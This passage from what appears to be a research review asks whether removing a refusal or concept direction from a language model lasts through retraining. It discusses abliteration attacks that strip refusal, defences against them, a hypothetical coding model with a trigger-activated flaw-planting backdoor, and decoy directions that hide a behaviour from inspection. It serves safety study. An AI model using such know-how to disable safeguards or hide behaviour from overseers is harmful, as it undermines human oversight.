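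Published results probably also make directions look more effective than they are. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing each concept's direction with removing ten random ones, for 17 concepts in 29 base models, and finds that the choice of direction matters. The comparison leaves out cases where removing the concept's direction didn't make the concept harder to detect, including most cases in the two smallest GPT-2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, the removal took out almost no detectable information. These tests measure whether a concept can still be detected, not how the model behaves, but research on behaviour has the same bias if researchers seldom report directions whose removal changes nothing.

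## Whether a removal survives training and counts as a repair

Most of these experiments tested a model right after the removal and didn't train it again. Developers who want to get rid of an unwanted behaviour need it to stay gone if they train the model again. Suppose they inspect the internals of a coding model and find that it plants security flaws whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. They estimate a direction from prompts that trigger the flaws and similar prompts that don't. When they remove that direction at every layer, the model stops planting the flaws.

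The refusal experiments make it plausible that removing a single direction can disable an unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that every unwanted behaviour has such a direction. A removal also may not work under every system prompt, since Llama-2 largely kept refusing with its default one. Nor do the experiments show what happens when the developers next update the model, which usually means more training.

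### What an edit leaves for training to rebuild

Developers would probably write the removal into the weights, so that it needs no extra step when the model runs. A component writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and the edit replaces W with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

Here rᵀW lists how much the component writes along r for each unit of its input. After the edit the list contains only zeros, because r has length one and so rᵀW' = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. Further training adds some change ΔW to the matrix, which gives

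rᵀ(W' + ΔW) = rᵀΔW

Further training can make the right-hand side nonzero again. If writing along r lowers the training loss, training will push the component towards doing so. The edit also leaves the matrices that read from the stream unchanged, so the model can still turn a signal along r into behaviour, and training only has to restore the writing of that signal. Developers could prevent this by keeping the removal active during training, as Nadaf did with the persona directions. The model could then relearn the behaviour only by some means that doesn't use r.

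Training can change refusal at least as thoroughly as an edit can. After Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the intact Llama-3 8B to comply with harmful requests, 0% of its answers contained refusal phrases and 8% were classified as safe, compared with 1% and 15% when they removed the direction instead. They didn't test whether training could restore refusal, but a behaviour that training removes so easily may be just as easy to restore.

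### Concepts that return after retraining

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of relearning, in which they removed neurons instead of a direction. They fine-tuned small language models to find and label names in text, ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and disabled the top half. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

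Lo and colleagues report that the concept of a place moved to earlier layers, where it tended to appear in neurons that had already responded to similar words. These neurons then represented a mixture of their old concept and the new one.

The retraining used the same task as the original training, so it directly rewarded the ability the researchers had removed. Developers who had just removed a behaviour wouldn't knowingly do that. The experiment's control also raises doubt about the ranking. In DistilGPT2, disabling a random half of the neurons lowered the F1 score from 0.443 to 0.219, a bigger drop than disabling the supposed place-name neurons caused. Evidently, the top-ranked neurons were not the ones that mattered most to this model, so its recovery from losing them is less impressive. The randomly damaged model also recovered, though more slowly, and reached 0.453 after eight passes.

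### A suppressed feature in a toy model

A model that relearns a concept from scratch can behave the same as one that never lost it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tries to tell the two apart in a network small enough to trace completely. The network takes 16 numbers, each representing a feature that is absent 90% of the time, compresses them into a hidden vector with four entries, and then reconstructs all 16. With only four entries, features have to share directions, and the main experiment makes two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions.

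They then trained the network to stop reporting B, while keeping the compression step fixed. They measured what was left with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that an input containing B gets a higher output for B than an input without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 100 networks, the average after suppression was 0.505. It rose to 0.815 when they restored one number, the bias on B's output, to a value saved before suppression. In a matched group of 30 networks, the score before suppression was 0.853.

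This works because the network adds the bias to an internal score for B and replaces any negative result with zero. For example, suppose the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A bias of −0.6 makes both outputs zero, so B seems to have vanished even though the score still differs between the two cases. A bias of −0.1 gives outputs of 0.4 and 0, which makes B visible again.

The recovery was partial. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. Another intervention, which ignored the sign of the score, made the output for B much larger. But the output now rose most when A was present, so AUROC fell to 0.159, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A test for whether a behaviour has returned should therefore check that the output rises for the right inputs, not just that it rises.

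When the researchers also trained the compression step during the suppression, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear probe on the hidden vector did little better than guessing (0.511, down from 0.867). A more flexible classifier still detected B, with a score of 0.722, down from 0.931, so relying on the first two checks would have led to the wrong conclusion that B was gone. The remaining signal was fragile, as adding a little noise to the hidden vector lowered that classifier's score to 0.502.

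Further training can also shrink a suppressed feature. Samanta and colleagues took networks with B suppressed and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's vector in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. In this setup B carries no information about the other features, so representing it in the shared hidden layer only disturbs their reconstruction, and training reduces the disturbance. When they kept B out of the inputs, its vector didn't change. Whether more training revives or erodes what remains of a feature after removal may therefore depend on what that training rewards and whether the feature appears in its data.

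The same networks also put a price on removing a direction outright. If ρ is the cosine between the directions of A and B, removing B's direction leaves A's with a squared length of

1 − ρ²

of its original value. For a cosine of 0.4 that is 84%. For A and B, which point in opposite directions, it is zero. Removing B's direction did bring the detection of B down to guessing, but it more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457.

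Samanta and colleagues say their results don't establish how unlearning works in language models. Directional ablation of refusal also differs from their suppression because it removes a signal from the residual stream, whereas their bias only hid one. The two are more alike in that, after ablation, a chat model still receives the harmful request and does much of the same computation on it.

### Training that makes refusal harder to remove

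If refusal depends on one direction because of how developers trained the model, different training should change that. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan et al. (2024) fine-tuned three chat models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removed the refusal direction from the residual stream during much of that training. During those steps, a model could do well only by refusing in some other way. They re-estimated the direction every few steps because it shifts as the weights change. They also trained on harmless requests with helpful answers, leaving the direction in place, so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

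The table shows compliance with harmful requests after directional ablation, averaged over three automated judges. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples without removing the direction.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | Trained with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

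Additional standard refusal training made little difference in Llama-3 but halved compliance in Gemma. Removing the direction during training helped in all three models, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.7 points.

Later researchers had less success with this method. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained eight models with it and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average after ablation was 0.734, only slightly below the 0.801 of the model without the extra training. They also computed an overall score that combines low harm with coherent, relevant answers and retained knowledge. On five of the eight models, this score was worse with the method than with no defence. In Mistral-7B, a version of which both Yu and Brugere tested, it improved from 0.251 to 0.373. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a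 rival method and ran their own version of the training, so the fault may lie partly in the replication. But *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* left the method out of its comparisons because its researchers couldn't reliably reproduce the published results either.

Extended-refusal fine-tuning trains a model to give longer refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic. They paired 4,289 harmful requests with answers that give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. They fine-tuned three models on these pairs and 5,711 harmless examples, then looked for a new refusal direction in each fine-tuned model and removed it.

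| Model | Refusal after removal, standard | Refusal after removal, extended | Coherent answers after removal, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

All the standard models stayed fully coherent after the removal, while the extended models lost some coherence and two of them lost about five points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities.

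They attribute the robustness to a refusal signal spread over many dimensions, but they didn't compare their models with ones fine-tuned on the same number of short refusals. The Gemma figures from Yu and colleagues suggest that such training alone could account for some of the gain. The timing of the refusal may also matter. These models refuse only after a paragraph of overview, while the direction comes from tokens at the end of the prompt, where the model may not yet represent the coming refusal in the same way. Brugere and colleagues include the method in their survey but didn't retest it.

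*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* provides the cleanest evidence that training determines how many directions refusal needs. The paper reports retraining a model over ten rounds, each time with every refusal direction found so far removed. Each round yielded one new direction, and removing all ten from the final Llama-3-8B model raised compliance from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten at the end raised compliance to 97%. The two versions differed only in whether the model could still use the earlier directions during training. However, a new search of the finished model might find directions beyond those ten.

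Brugere and colleagues' own method makes the direction harder to find. It trains a model to refuse as before while reducing

d = (difference between the two averages along r)² ÷ (sum of the two variances along r)

so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-in-means direction. If the averages are 7 and 2 and each variance is 1, d is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5, and the groups barely overlap. With variances of 25 it is 0.5, and they overlap heavily. Removing the estimated direction from the trained Qwen2.5-7B left an average harm score of 0.052. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a search that optimises a new direction on the trained model, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method does.

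These methods protect a behaviour that developers want to keep, but training could also accidentally spread an unwanted behaviour over several routes, making it just as hard to remove. Developers can't assume that an unwanted behaviour will be as concentrated as refusal is in ordinary chat models.

### A lost response and the knowledge behind it

Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing most harmful requests but leaves much of its knowledge of which requests are harmful. The altered Llama-3 8B could still pick out requests that a chat model should turn down, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues used a cruder measure, the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request in the model's final hidden state. After the removal, the three standard models kept 62% to 74% of this distance,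 although they refused at most a fifth of harmful requests. Some of the distance may reflect topic or wording instead of harm.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that their extended-refusal models kept refusing because they kept more of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. The Llama-2 figures don't fit this explanation well. After the removal, the distance was 83.3 in the standard model and 61.0 in the extended-refusal model, yet the standard model refused 20.7% of requests and the extended-refusal model refused 92.7%. Unless the two models' activations differ in scale, a model can separate harmful requests clearly and still answer them, because it also needs something that connects recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

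The coding model could end up in the same state. It can recognise the company's name and write flawed programs, and it has learned to write them when the name appears. Removing a direction may break only the link between the two. Developers would want to keep the knowledge of security flaws anyway, because reviewing code requires it. But while both abilities remain, a little training might be enough to link them again.

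A removal that stops a behaviour is a repair if the behaviour stays away through the changes the model will ordinarily undergo, and a suppression if a small change would bring it back. The difference is one of degree, since enough training on flawed code would teach almost any model to write it.

### Tests for a claimed repair

Testing on new prompts shows whether the removal affects the behaviour in general or only on prompts worded like those used to find the direction. The new prompts should differ in style, language and system prompt, not just come from an unused part of the same collection. Yu and colleagues' robust Llama-3 still gave harmful answers to some requests when added text led it to reply in Italian or in slang. They suspect this is because they computed the direction from ordinary English instructions. For the coding model, developers could test prompts that refer to the company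 indirectly or in another language.

Long outputs show whether the behaviour returns after an opening without it, as refusal did in the deflecting answers from Gemma-2-9B. Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their robust model. With the direction removed, it began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined or explained the danger. In a coding task, a model might write several safe functions before an unsafe one.

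Removing a random direction as a control shows whether the effect depends on the chosen direction or whether any similar disturbance would stop the behaviour. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports this control for refusal in four models. Removing the estimated direction at every layer lowered refusal rates from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random one had no effect. The quality of the answers also needs checking, because a coding model that plants no flaws only because it can no longer write working programs hasn't been repaired. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, one defended Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question.

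Developers can test whether another route remains by searching for the behaviour's direction again. They would run the altered model on the prompts that used to trigger the behaviour and on similar neutral ones, then take the difference in means again. While the removal is in force, r·x is zero for every stream vector x, so the new difference must be perpendicular to r. If adding it brings the behaviour back, the model can still produce that behaviour by another route. One search may not be enough. Repeated searches raised compliance to 58% in Llama-3-8B, even with the best of the fine-tuned defences (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026, *Decoy Direction Optimization*).

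Failing to find a direction is weaker evidence, because the usual estimate can miss the direction of a behaviour that the model still has. Muhamed and colleagues exploit this by adding a strong decoy signal to the model, so that the search finds the decoy while refusal continues through its original route. Removing a single direction from Llama-3-8B then produced 1.8% compliance, compared with 85% without the decoy. Ordinary training wouldn't usually plant decoys, but it could produce a signal that linear methods miss, like the one that only the flexible classifier found in the toy networks. If a classifier still detects the company's name, the model still recognises the name, but the flaws won't necessarily return.

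Modest further training shows how easily a removed behaviour returns. Developers could first continue training on the kind of data they already plan to use, which contains no examples of the behaviour. If the behaviour reappears, the removal has failed at its basic purpose. They could then train on a few examples of the behaviour and compare the model with one that never had it. Both would eventually learn it, but if the altered model learns much faster, the removal must have left something in place. Lo and colleagues did not measure how quickly an undamaged model learns the task for comparison, and none of these studies removed the direction for an existing behaviour and then ran all five tests.
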